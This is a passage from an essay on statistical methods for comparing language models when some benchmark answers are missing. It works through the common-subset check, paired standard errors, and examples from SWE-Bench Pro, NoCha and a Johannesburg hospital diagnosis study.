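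The argument for using the 7.4-point figure is that finishing is part of the task. That holds for anyone using this model with this harness, but the argument is weaker for claims about GPT-5 in general, because the model might have answered in another harness.

The logs don't show whether GPT-5 or the test setup was at fault for GPT-5's 107 missing submissions. Of these, 53 ended in an unspecified error, 24 ended because a command took too long, and 13 ended because the whole run took too long. Another nine filled the context window, seven had badly formatted output, and one has no recorded reason. As nilenso points out, the harness assigns these labels, not the model. A command can take too long because the machine is slow or because the model chose a bad command. Slow test suites are probably not the main reason commands took too long, since Sonnet ran full test suites about ten times as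 often as GPT-5 and lost only one submission to a slow command.

GPT-5 had far more trouble with its tools than Sonnet. nilenso flagged 19.9% of GPT-5's steps as failures, against 4.8% of Sonnet's, and attributed nine-tenths of GPT-5's failures to tool calls. In 307 runs, GPT-5's commands ended with a stray closing bracket left over from the format used to pass commands to the harness. In 291 runs, it called a patching command that was not installed.

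Repeatedly calling a command that doesn't exist could be the model's mistake or the harness's. A careful engineer would stop calling it, but a harness that provided the command would have removed the problem. At least 184 of the 291 affected runs still ended in a submission.

The number of missing submissions depends on whether submissions with errors count as missing. The harness recorded an error, such as a timeout or a full context window, for 185 of GPT-5's 623 submissions and 75 of Sonnet's. If these were counted as missing, the answer rate would be 60% for GPT-5 and 88% for Sonnet.

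Tests with other harnesses suggest that the harness matters a lot, at least for OpenAI's models. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent, with Terminus-2, which gives the model a plain command line. The GPT models always did better in Codex, by about 4 points for GPT-5.4 and 25 for GPT-5. These figures don't separate missing patches from bad ones, so they don't show how many of the 107 tasks a better harness would have saved. Still, the gaps make it hard to treat an all-cases score from a single harness as a measure of the model alone.

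### What happened when the limits changed

Evaluators rarely see how a model would have done on the cases it left unanswered. SWE-Bench Pro gives a rough idea, because Deng and colleagues published GPT-5 results under both tight and loose limits.

Under the tight limits, each run could take at most 50 turns and cost at most $2. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort resolved 25.9% of the 731 tasks, or about 189. Of its 541 failed runs, 394 ended without a submission, which is 54% of all tasks. It submitted about 336 patches, and 56% of them worked. Its score is therefore 26% if an evaluator counts missing patches as failures, or 56% if the evaluator excludes them.

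In the main results, without the $2 cap, GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of tasks, so the all-cases score was about 16 points too low and the answered-only score about 14 points too high. If GPT-5 would have repeated its earlier results on the tasks it had submitted, the extra 16 points came from the tasks it had not submitted. It would then have resolved about 29% of those, roughly half its rate on the tasks it had submitted.

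This estimate is rough because looser limits may also have improved some of the patches that GPT-5 submitted the first time, and some tasks probably still went without a submission. The failure counts may also be unreliable. GPT-5's count matches its score to within one run, but the same table lists 789 failed runs for GPT-4o on a benchmark with 731 public tasks.

The paper's explanation of the missing patches is also open to question. The team had GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failed run and pick a cause, and it chose tool use for 380 of the 394. Yet the score rose by 16 points in a run without the spending cap. GPT-5 may have lost turns to tool errors and then hit the limit before it could recover, in which case both the tools and the limits contributed to the missing patches.

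The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, also lists GPT-5 at 41.78%, 5.5 points above the run that nilenso analysed. Resolving 40 (37%) of the 107 tasks missing from that run would account for the whole difference, and GPT-5 resolved 42.5% of the tasks it submitted. The runs may also differ in settings such as reasoning effort.

All these models are now well behind the leaders. Scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*. Missing submissions would lower scores more at that level. A model that submitted 85.3% of the tasks, as GPT-5 did, and resolved 80% of those would lose almost 12 points.

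Sonnet 4.5 scores 43.60% on the leaderboard, 1.8 points ahead of GPT-5, with every missing patch counted as a failure. This lead is very close to the gap on answered cases in nilenso's logs, but the match is weak support for comparing only answered cases, because Scale Labs gives each score a margin of about 3.5 points either way.

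## How the common-subset check is done

To run the common-subset check, an evaluator recomputes each model's average mark using only the cases that every compared model answered. This requires no new calls to the models, so it takes very little extra work if the evaluator has saved the mark for each case. The evaluator has to make a few choices before averaging.

### Building the common subset

The evaluator first records which cells of the table hold an answer. The rule for what counts as an answer must not depend on whether the answer was right. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) used such a rule in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. They put 1,273 medical licensing questions to 15 ordinary language model configurations and 13 "decision models", which pick one option from a fixed list and give a probability for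 each option. Their script retried a failed request up to ten times and kept the first readable answer, right or wrong.

Retries recovered 225 of the 240 failed answers and raised GLM-5's score from 89.71% to 94.97%. Retrying before the check makes sense because the check drops a case for every model if any one of them failed to answer it.

The next choice is which models to compare, since a single model with no valid answers leaves the common subset empty. In *Seeing Is Not Acting*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried 15 models on WARD, a benchmark built from hospital records. A model reads a patient's record up to a decision point, then sets out the relevant evidence, the patient's state and the next steps in a fixed format. Three of the models broke the format at all 240 decision points, so no shared comparison could include them. When a model fails on only some cases, the evaluator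 has to drop either those cases or the model. Hung dropped three of eight models to get a table without gaps.

The evaluator then keeps the cases that all the remaining models answered and recalculates every score on them, using the benchmark's scoring rule. This can change how much each case counts. If a benchmark gives each subject equal weight and one subject loses half its cases, each remaining case in that subject counts twice as much as before.

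Evaluators can then compare each model's score on the common subset with its own answered-only score and with the other models' scores on that subset.

### Each model against itself

Comparing a model with itself tests whether the excluded cases were harder for it. Suppose it answered $n$ cases with an average of $A$, and averaged $S$ on the $k$ cases in the common subset. Its total mark on the other $n-k$ cases is whatever remains after subtracting one total from the other, so its average on them is:

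$$E = \frac{nA - kS}{n-k}$$

In the invented ten-case table from the start, Model B answered nine cases and got seven right. Six of those nine cases are in the common subset, and it got five of them right, so it got two of the other three right.

A reader needs only the two published scores and the two case counts to calculate $E$. It is worth doing, because the published scores can look alike even if the excluded cases were much harder. Rearranging the formula shows why:

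$$A - S = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(E - S)$$

If a tenth of a model's answers fall outside the common subset and it did 20 points worse on those, its two published scores differ by only 2 points. The more informative comparison is between $E$ and $S$. Those two averages have no cases in common, so for marks of right or wrong the standard error of the gap between them is:

$$\text{SE}(S-E) = \sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{k} + \frac{E(1-E)}{n-k}}$$

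Rounding limits how precisely a reader can recover $E$. If both published scores are rounded to a tenth of a point, each can be off by up to 0.05, so $E$ can be off by up to $0.05\,(n+k)/(n-k)$. This error is small when the excluded set is large but can reach several points when the set is very small.

$E$ covers only the excluded cases that the model answered. The average mark it would have got on the cases it did not answer, called $U$ in the previous section, is still unknown.

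### The models against each other

On the common subset every model faces the same cases, so no model can gain a lead by skipping the hard ones. Scoring the same cases also makes the comparison more precise. Some questions are hard for almost every model and some are easy for all of them, and this variation cancels when the evaluator subtracts one model's mark from the other's case by case. With $d_i$ as the difference on case $i$ and $\bar d$ as the average difference, the standard error is:

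$$\text{SE}(\bar d) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i}(d_i-\bar d)^2}{k(k-1)}}$$

If each mark is either right or wrong, the size of this error depends on how often the two models disagree. Let $a$ be the number of cases that only the first model got right and $b$ the number that only the second got right. Then:

$$\bar d = \frac{a-b}{k}, \qquad \text{SE}(\bar d) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(a-b)^2}{k}}$$

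Freyer and colleagues published these counts for two of their decision models, JEV and Luna Decisions. Only JEV was right on 60 of the 1,273 questions, and only Luna was right on 70. JEV therefore scored 0.79 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 0.90 points. The standard error would be 1.26 points if the two scores were treated as coming from separate sets of questions. Pairing the answers reduced the error here about as much as doubling the number of questions would have.

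The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, runs from −2.54 to 0.97. The researchers got almost the same interval (−2.51 to 0.94) by bootstrapping. They drew 1,273 questions at random with replacement, keeping the models' answers to each question together, then recalculated the difference. They repeated this 10,000 times.

Luna refused two questions, and the main result counts both as wrong. On the 1,271 questions that both models answered, JEV scored 0.87 points lower than Luna. Excluding the two refused questions widened the gap from ten questions to eleven, so JEV must have got exactly one of them right. Removing 108 questions that seemed to refer to images the models never saw had a larger effect, shrinking the gap to 0.26 points. None of these gaps is big enough to show which model is better.

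Both standard error formulas assume that the cases are independent. WARD breaks this assumption by taking several decision points from each patient, so a model that misreads one patient may lose marks at all of that patient's decision points. Ding and colleagues therefore bootstrapped whole patients instead of single decision points.

### A worked example with whole novels

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) is an early example that includes enough counts to follow every step. Its benchmark, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels, most of them newly published. One claim in each pair is true and the other is a slightly altered, false version. A model reads the whole novel and judges each claim separately. It gets credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly, so guessing would score 25%.

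The six commercial models answered very different numbers of pairs. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo could accept only 128,000 tokens, which ruled out the longer books, while the Claude models could accept 200,000. The Gemini models could fit every book but returned a "prohibited content" error in about 48% of cases, which the researchers attributed to copyright. All six models answered the same 354 pairs. The last column below comes from the published counts.

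| Model | Pairs answered | Answered-only | Common-subset | Excluded pairs it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 617 | 55.8% | 58.2% | 138/263 = 52.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 937 | 49.4% | 50.8% | 283/583 = 48.5% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 514 | 48.1% | 48.3% | 76/160 = 47.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 937 | 41.0% | 40.7% | 240/583 = 41.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 617 | 40.2% | 40.1% | 106/263 = 40.3% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 515 | 34.2% | 35.0% | 52/161 = 32.3% |

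GPT-4o's score changed the most, rising by 2.4 points on the common subset because it did 5.7 points worse on the excluded pairs than on the common ones. The standard error of that gap is 4.0 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 Turbo, which had the same context limit and answered the same number of pairs, did equally well on both sets. There is no good evidence here that the excluded pairs were harder in general.

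The last column covers different books for different models. GPT-4o's 263 excluded pairs came from novels short enough for its context window, so they were probably excluded because Gemini refused them. Gemini Pro's 160 excluded pairs probably came mostly from novels too long for the GPT models. Its score on those pairs was within a point of its score on the common subset, so the longer books don't seem to have lowered its score much.

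These results don't show how GPT-4o would have done on the novels it couldn't fit. In a test that comes closer, Karpinska and colleagues used a keyword search to pick the 50 most relevant excerpts from each book and gave GPT-4o only those, which let it answer all 1,001 pairs. It scored 51.0% on the common subset (minus one pair) and 48.9% on the remaining 648. With 25 excerpts, the scores were 46.5% and 42.7%. The remaining pairs may have been slightly harder, but both gaps are about one standard error or less. Fifty excerpts also cover a smaller share of a long book than of a short one, so the test is an imperfect guide to how GPT-4o would have done with the full text.

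The six models ranked in the same order on the common subset as on the pairs each had answered, but some of the leads were small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4 Turbo by two pairs out of 354. Claude 3 Opus beat Gemini Pro by nine, which is statistically significant under the paired formula only if the two models disagreed on 21 pairs or fewer. Two models that are each right about half the time are unlikely to disagree so rarely.

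GPT-4o's lead of 26 pairs over Opus is more secure. It would still narrowly pass the same test if the two models' successes were unrelated. However, claims about the same book aren't independent, so the true error is larger.

The researchers left the open-weight models (those anyone can download) out of the common subset because including them would have cut it to just over 100 pairs. Those models all scored below 25%, so excluding them took little away from the comparison.

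NoCha's online leaderboard has columns for accuracy, correct pairs and attempted pairs, but none for a common subset. Readers can see that two models attempted different numbers of pairs, but not how they compare on the pairs both attempted. According to an unofficial copy of the page, *Genie Lamp A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, coverage is also unequal because the team added 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024 and tested only some of the models on them.

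The longest novel in the original set has about 336,000 tokens, which would fit in today's million-token context windows. Length would therefore exclude few or no pairs for newer models, but these models might still refuse copyrighted books.

### One subset for all models, or one for each pair

An evaluator can instead compare each pair of models on the cases both answered, which is usually a larger subset than the cases every model answered. *MTVA-Bench* does this for models next to each other in its ranking.

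The drawback of comparing models in pairs is that the results don't combine into a single ranking. Each model has a different score against each opponent, and the results can even be circular, with model A beating B on the cases both answered, B beating C on theirs, and C beating A on theirs. A single subset of cases that every model answered gives each model one score, so it can't produce a circle, but it shrinks as the evaluator adds models.

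In WARD, Ding and colleagues compared eight models in pairs, and each pair shared between 192 and 232 of the 240 decision points. A single subset for all eight would have held at most 192, the number shared by the pair with the least overlap, and as few as 145 if the models' 95 invalid responses all fell on different decision points.

The team scored the models in three ways. The main analysis treated invalid responses as empty, which makes it much like an all-cases score. The second used only each model's valid responses, and the third used only the cases where both models in a pair gave valid responses.

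The valid-only analysis changed the leader on only one of the nine measures, stopping accuracy, which is how often the model correctly decides whether to keep investigating, continue treatment, wait for a result or discharge the patient. Kimi K3 led Qwen3.7-Max by 72.09% to 71.76% in the main analysis, but Qwen led with 74.13% on valid responses. The change means very little, because the original gap was only a third of a point and Qwen's score has a 95% interval of about 67% to 80%.

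The paired analysis gave similar results to the main one. Eight models make 28 pairs, which gives 252 comparisons over the nine measures. In 246 of them, the same model was ahead in both analyses.

Each of the eight models gave a valid response at least 87% of the time, so few answers were missing. The analysis left out the three scorable models with the most invalid responses, and the published counts suggest that the treatment of missing answers matters more for those. Qwen3-14B gave a valid response at 83 of the 240 decision points, and 45 of its stopping decisions were correct. Qwen3-32B gave 188 valid responses, and 88 of its decisions were correct. Qwen3-32B scores higher over all 240 points (37% to 19%) but lower when only valid responses are counted (47% to 54%).

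A gap of 7 points on samples this small is only about one standard error, so the smaller model isn't clearly better. But the larger model's 18-point lead seems to come from producing valid output more often rather than from making better decisions. A paired comparison would help settle this, though the two models might share as few as 31 valid decision points.

Pairing also works for comparing a single model's answers under two conditions. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares five models' answers to 62 political questionnaire items in three languages. Each comparison between two languages uses only the items that the same model validly answered in both. According to the paper, missing answers therefore can't create a difference between languages by themselves. If a model always gave the same answer in both languages, the difference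 would be zero whichever items were missing. Missing items could still make a real difference look larger or smaller, but 3,711 of 3,720 responses were usable, so they could have had little effect.

### When only a few answers are missing

A small share of missing answers can still remove many cases from the common subset. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) asked 18 models to write ten replies to each of 112 everyday writing tasks, such as emails and social posts. It scored the replies for signs of formulaic AI prose, including repeated openings and stock phrases. Only 232 of the 20,160 replies (1.15%) were missing, all from three models, Muse Spark 1.1 (140), GPT-5.6 Luna (77) and GLM 5.2 (15).

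The missing replies were also concentrated in a few tasks. Luna had no replies for six of the 27 workplace chat tasks, and Muse Spark had none for five of the 27 essay tasks. Muse Spark has the best essay score, but that score is based on at most 22 of the 27 tasks.

Roongta and colleagues recalculated the ranking using only the tasks for which all 18 models had complete results. Based on their counts, this must have removed between 14 and 26 of the 112 tasks (13% to 23%), although only about 1% of the replies were missing.

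Kimi K2.6 still had the lowest (best) score and Mistral Large the highest. Seven models in between changed places, but each stayed within the range of ranks that the team had calculated by resampling the tasks. This is a weak test because some ranges are very wide, with DeepSeek V4 Pro's covering ten ranks. Muse Spark and MiniMax M3 also had the same rounded score of 23.1, so a tiny change could swap them.

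Removing a fifth of the tasks would change some models' ranks even if the missing replies had nothing to do with difficulty. An evaluator could measure this effect by repeatedly removing the same number of tasks at random and counting how many models change rank each time. If random removal typically changes the ranks of seven models, the changes in the ranking are not evidence that the missing replies distorted it.

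The effect can also be negligible, as with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from Python projects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", explains that the research group uses only 484 of the tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its systems. Some of their tests need network access, for example. Epoch AI excludes these 16 for every model, so its scores all cover the same cases. Scores published by AI companies did not always cover the same cases. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic later fixed the problem tasks and used all 500.

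Sixteen tasks are 3.2% of the benchmark, so leaving them out can change a score by at most 3.2 points, and only for a model that solved all the other tasks and none of these. The real effect is probably far smaller, since 11 of the 16 had already been solved by at least one model on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5 Mini, which scored 59.9% on the full set and would score 59.8% without the 16 tasks.

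By the formula for $E$, those figures imply that GPT-5 Mini solved about 63% of the excluded tasks, but rounding alone could move that estimate by 3 points. The two scores may also have been swapped. A single run on 500 tasks cannot score 59.9%, because each task is worth 0.2 points, but 299 out of 500 is 59.8% and 290 out of 484 is 59.9%. If the scores were swapped, GPT-5 Mini solved nine of the 16 excluded tasks, not ten, and the exclusion raised its score by 0.1 points instead of lowering it.

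## The check applied to ten models and 300 hospital cases

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, a South African hospital study published in April 2026, contains one of the fullest published versions of the common-subset check. The researchers had ten language models diagnose the same 300 inpatients from their records. Two Claude models gave no diagnosis for about a third of the patients, while the other eight each left at most 13 undiagnosed. The paper reports every model's scores on the cases it answered and on the 195 cases that all ten answered. It also reports scores for the hospital's own doctors, who had diagnosed all 300 patients. The researchers called the project VALID, short for Validation of LLMs versus Doctors in Diagnosis.

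### The patients and the reference diagnoses

The team collected the records of 539 patients discharged between March and October 2025 from Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital, a large public hospital in Johannesburg. About four-fifths of the records came from internal medicine and the rest from paediatrics. Every record had laboratory results and at least one other kind of test, such as an X-ray, an ECG or a CT scan. The team left out patients who lacked an essential test, such as suspected stroke patients without brain imaging. A third of the 539 patients had disorders of the central nervous system, so CT and MRI scans were common.

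Pairs of specialists then reviewed 300 of the records. The two specialists studied each case separately, then met to agree on a diagnosis, an explanation of their reasoning, and a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions worth considering when the patient arrived). Their agreed answer became the reference for scoring all other answers.

The team picked 139 of the 300 cases at random, with some balancing across types of illness, and called them the Balanced subset. The other 161, the Discordant subset, were cases where the models had disagreed most with the diagnosis recorded on the ward, which suggests that either the doctors or the models were wrong. All ten models and the ward doctors scored lower on the Discordant cases.

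The reference diagnoses are not always right. The two most senior panels re-examined 20 cases on which the models and the first panels disagreed most. Nine of the ten models scored higher against the senior panels' diagnoses than the first panels did. The team chose these 20 cases because they were disputed, so they do not reliably show how often the reference is wrong in the other 280.

### A jury that includes three of the contestants

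A jury of three models (Claude 4.1 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3) marked the diagnoses, because there were thousands, too many for specialists to mark by hand. Each juror compared each diagnosis with the reference and gave four marks from 1 to 5, one each for the diagnosis, the differential diagnosis, the clinical reasoning and patient safety. A safety mark of 1 means that treatment based on the diagnosis could kill the patient or cause severe permanent harm. Each final mark is the average of the three jurors' marks.

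The ward notes did not record the doctors' reasoning. To compare doctors with models, the team therefore used a weighted score called $S_3$, which leaves the reasoning mark out:

$$S_3 = 0.4 \times \text{diagnosis} + 0.2 \times \text{differential} + 0.4 \times \text{safety}$$

GPT-5.1 averaged 3.36, 3.04 and 3.50 on these three marks, for an $S_3$ of 3.35. A second score, $S_4$, adds the reasoning mark, with weights of 0.3 for the diagnosis, 0.1 for the differential, 0.3 for reasoning and 0.3 for safety.

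All three jurors were also among the models being tested, so they might favour diagnoses from their own company's models. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) tested the jury on 330 diagnoses that the specialists had also marked. The jurors gave diagnoses from their own company's models at most 0.041 points more on average, and the 95% intervals all included zero. Each juror contributes a third of the final mark, so even a real bias of that size would add only about 0.014 points.

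The jury was stricter than the specialists by roughly 0.9 to 1.3 points, depending on the mark, and jurors rarely gave a 5. A single juror gave exactly the same mark as the specialists only 20% to 32% of the time. But the jury ranked eight of the diagnosing agents in much the same order as the specialists did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.78, where 1 would be an identical order. This agreement is good enough for comparing averages over 200 or 300 patients, but not for trusting the mark on any one patient.

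The team also published scores calibrated to match the specialists' marks. Calibration raises every score while the maximum stays at 5, so the gaps between models narrow. Scores below are raw unless noted, because raw scores show the effect of missing answers more clearly.

The jurors received the diagnoses and the reference but not the patient's images, so Opus could grade other models' diagnoses of patients it could not diagnose because their records were too large.

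### How one image limit set the common subset

The ten models came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and all have since been superseded. The paper dates the calls to October 2025, but that can't be quite right for GPT-5.1, because the version tested is dated 13 November.

Ten models and 300 patients make 3,000 possible diagnoses, and the models returned 2,734. The two Claude models account for 208 of the 266 missing diagnoses, mainly because Anthropic capped requests at 100 images. Google accepted up to 3,000 images per request, and its three models failed to return only two diagnoses in total. The researchers attribute the other losses to OpenAI's cap of 500 images and a 10 MB limit on requests to xAI's Grok. The image cap probably doesn't explain all of OpenAI's losses, because its four models had the same cap but returned no diagnosis for different numbers of patients, from nine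 for o4-mini to 13 for GPT-5 Mini. The researchers allowed up to five attempts at a call that failed for other reasons, and some calls may have failed every time.

Only 9% of the diagnoses were missing, but the common subset leaves out 35% of the patients. Opus answered 195 cases, the same number as in the common subset, so every other model must have answered those cases too, and the excluded cases are exactly the ones Opus didn't answer. In the NoCha test on whole novels, by contrast, Gemini's refusals and GPT-4o's context window removed different books.

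The researchers say all 105 excluded cases had more than 100 images. The counts don't fit this perfectly, because Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered two of those cases under the same 100-image cap.

Anthropic's cap also affected the images given to the eight models from other companies. A CT or MRI scan can have hundreds of frames, and the team cut every scan with more than 90 to 90 evenly spaced ones. They chose that number to keep the gaps between slices to 10 mm or less while getting as many diagnoses as possible from Claude. The median patient had 91 images, which would be consistent with one shortened scan and a one-page report. A patient with two long scans would still have gone over the cap.

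The comparison was fair in that every model got the same shortened scans, but Gemini could have accepted far more frames, and the study has no results for it with the full scans. If extra frames help, the results understate what Gemini could do on both the common subset and the full set of cases.

### The scores on both sets of cases

The researchers give each model's average on the cases it answered and on the common subset. The last column below applies the earlier formula for excluded cases to those figures. The number in brackets is how many excluded cases the model answered.

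| | Cases answered | Answered-only $S_3$ | Common-subset $S_3$ | Average on excluded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 288 | 3.35 | 3.32 | 3.41 (93) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 3.24 | 3.20 | 3.31 (105) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Preview) | 298 | 3.22 | 3.20 | 3.26 (103) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 287 | 3.19 | 3.14 | 3.30 (92) |
| o3 | 290 | 3.19 | 3.17 | 3.23 (95) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 197 | 3.17 | 3.17 | – (2) |
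| Grok 4.1 | 288 | 2.93 | 2.98 | 2.83 (93) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 300 | 2.92 | 2.89 | 2.98 (105) |
| o4-mini | 291 | 2.88 | 2.87 | 2.90 (96) |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 195 | 2.87 | 2.87 | – (0) |
| Ward doctors | 300 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 (105) |

The Claude models do not appear to have gained by skipping hard cases. If they had, the other models should have done worse on the cases Claude skipped, but seven of the eight scored slightly higher on those cases than on the common subset. Grok was the only exception. The ward doctors, who had no image cap, did equally well on both sets.

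Rounding makes some of these differences doubtful. The published scores have two decimal places, so each average in the last column can be off by up to 0.03. For o4-mini, the difference of about 0.03 between the two sets of cases could come entirely from rounding. Sonnet has only two excluded cases, so its average could be off by almost a full point and is left out of the table.

Chance is a bigger problem. The team estimated the uncertainty of a score over 300 cases at about 3%, or roughly 0.1 points either way. That implies a standard error of about 0.1 points for the difference between a model's averages on the common and excluded cases. The largest differences, 0.16 points up for GPT-5 Mini and 0.16 down for Grok, are about one and a half standard errors.

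Seven out of eight is weaker agreement than it looks, because the models tend to do well and badly on the same patients. The correlation between two models' scores is typically about 0.59, so a few easy patients among the 105 would raise most of the models' scores together.

The ranking changed little. Sonnet moved from sixth to joint fourth, although its score did not change, because o3 and GPT-5 Mini scored lower on the common subset than on all the cases they had answered. The two large Gemini models became tied for second. The gap between the six leading models and the four behind them shrank from 0.24 to 0.16 points because Grok's score rose and GPT-5 Mini's fell.

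On the common subset, Sonnet takes third place on $S_4$, one of the study's two primary outcomes, with 3.27 to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 3.24. It is also third on the calibrated $S_4$. On the cases each model answered, Gemini had been ahead by 0.01. The researchers report that GPT-5.1 and the two large Gemini models kept the top three places, but this is true only of $S_3$, the other primary outcome. Sonnet's lead of 0.03 on $S_4$ isn't enough to call it the better model.

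In a note to the main results, the researchers put the effect of the exclusion at 0.01. That is close to the average change across the ten models, where rises and falls partly cancel. The largest change in raw $S_3$ for a single model was 0.05, for both Grok and GPT-5 Mini, which is still small on a scale from 1 to 5.

The study also compared the models in pairs, counting how often each had the higher $S_3$ on the same case, which is only possible when both gave a diagnosis. GPT-5.1 scored higher than every other model in at least 52% of the cases compared, with ties counted separately, so its first place doesn't depend on which patients the other models didn't diagnose.

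### Were patients with many images harder to diagnose?

The researchers conclude from the check that using all the available diagnoses gives a fair comparison of the models, and that cases with many images "did not prove more difficult to diagnose".

In the caption to their table of common-subset scores, however, they note that all the excluded cases had more than 100 images and take this as a sign that complex cases come with more scans and X-rays. They also attribute the lower scores on the common subset, compared with the Balanced cases, mainly to greater difficulty.

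The second observation has a simpler explanation, unrelated to the number of images. The common subset has 93 Balanced cases and 102 Discordant ones, which the team drew from disputed diagnoses. Models score lower on it than on the Balanced cases because more than half of it is Discordant. The full set of 300 is a better comparison because its mix is almost the same as the common subset's (46% Balanced, against 48%). Most models scored slightly higher on the full set than on the common subset.

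The caption's claim linking images to complexity could still be true, but it is a guess, because nobody in the study rated how complex each case was. A patient with three scans may well have a more complicated illness than a patient with one but be no harder to diagnose, because doctors have found out more about the illness. The scores measure agreement with the specialists, who also had the scans and reports.

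The researchers suggest that extra images may have done no harm because each record also included the written radiology reports. A report describes what the scan shows, so a model can use the radiologist's findings even if it is poor at reading the scan. They leave this idea for future work, but the study contains some evidence on it.

Part of that evidence comes from an accident in the first run, when the researchers gave the models images of the reports that were only 128 by 128 pixels, too small for a person to read. They discovered this while analysing the cases that the senior panels had re-examined, and they reran everything with readable reports. Both runs included the actual scans.

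Scores were usually higher with readable reports. $S_4$ rose by 0.37 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 0.21 for GPT-5 Mini, and by about 0.15 each for o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It rose by only 0.09 for Sonnet and did not rise for Opus. So the reports gave most models useful information that they had not extracted from the scans alone.

The researchers call the Opus result anomalous. Missing answers may explain some of the anomaly, since the two Claude models with the smallest gains are also the two that answered only for patients with few images. If readable reports matter most when a patient has had several scans, the other models had more to gain. The team could check this by comparing the two runs on the common subset, but it hasn't published those scores. Missing answers can't be the full explanation, because Sonnet and Opus answered for almost the same patients and still differ by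 about 0.1.

The separate marks for the differential and final diagnoses are a second piece of evidence. The specialists' differential diagnosis covers what a doctor should consider when the patient arrives, before any test results come back, while the final diagnosis draws on all the information in the case, including those results. If scans and reports make the many-image cases easier, they should raise the final diagnosis mark more than the differential mark.

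The published averages fit this pattern. Across the eight models outside the Claude family, the average diagnosis mark was about 0.11 points higher on the excluded cases than on the common subset, while the average differential mark was about 0.03 points lower. GPT-5 Mini had the largest difference of any model, with a diagnosis mark of 3.34 on the excluded cases and 3.09 on the common subset. The ward doctors' marks differed in the same directions, with the diagnosis mark about 0.09 points higher on the excluded cases and the differential mark about 0.09 points lower.

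These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and they don't separate the effect of the reports from that of the scans. A direct test would run the many-image cases again without the reports. The team ran a version of this test by accident, but reported only each model's overall average.

Grok doesn't fit the pattern. All four of its marks were lower on the excluded cases, by about 0.12 points for the diagnosis and 0.22 for the differential. It may perform worse than the others on very long inputs, or the difference may be due to chance in a sample of 93 patients.

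### What happens if a missing diagnosis gets the lowest mark

The researchers' choice not to penalise models for missing diagnoses affects the ranking far more than the choice between the two sets of cases. The table below shows the $S_3$ each model would have if every missing diagnosis got a 1, the lowest mark on the scale. The last column is calculated from the published averages and counts.

| | Missing diagnoses | Answered-only $S_3$ | $S_3$ with 1 for each missing diagnosis |
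|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 12 | 3.35 | 3.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Preview) | 2 | 3.22 | 3.21 |
| o3 | 10 | 3.19 | 3.12 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 13 | 3.19 | 3.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| Grok 4.1 | 12 | 2.93 | 2.85 |
| o4-mini | 9 | 2.88 | 2.82 |
| Ward doctors | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 103 | 3.17 | 2.42 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 105 | 2.87 | 2.22 |

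Sonnet drops from sixth to ninth among the models and falls below the ward doctors, whose overall average it had beaten by 0.67 points on the patients it diagnosed. GPT-5.1 stays first, but its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro shrinks from 0.11 points to about 0.02.

The lowest mark is a very harsh guess at what Sonnet would have scored on the missing patients. To match the ward doctors over all 300 patients, it would have needed to average only 1.22 on the missing ones. No other model averaged below 2.83 on the excluded cases.

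Giving a blank the lowest mark also treats it as no better than a diagnosis that deserves a 1. A safety mark of 1 is for advice that could kill the patient. If a model returns an error, the doctor gets no help but isn't misled.

The researchers estimated that a penalty for unanswered cases would have cut the Claude scores by about a third and those of Grok and the OpenAI models by about 4%. Those figures assume a mark of zero for each unanswered case, which the scale doesn't have. Zeros would lower Sonnet's score from 2.42 to 2.08. With a mark of 1 instead, the Claude scores would fall by a little under a quarter.

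They give two reasons for leaving the penalty out. First, the missing diagnoses mostly reflect limits the companies had set in October 2025, which they expected the companies to relax considerably within two years. Second, a model's answer rate depends heavily on how many CT and MRI scans the sample contains. At a clinic that mainly takes X-rays, Claude would have answered nearly every case.

The first reason has held up well. Anthropic now accepts 600 images per request for most of its models. o4-mini answered 291 of the 300 cases under a cap of 500 images, so at most nine cases had more than 500. A current Claude model with the 600-image cap should be able to accept almost all 300 cases, unless some exceed the limit on total request size.

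Neither reason would have helped a hospital choosing a model in late 2025, because Claude would have given no diagnosis for about one in three patients like these. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers list the missing diagnoses as a limitation and call the answer rate a critical feature to monitor in real use.

### How the result travelled

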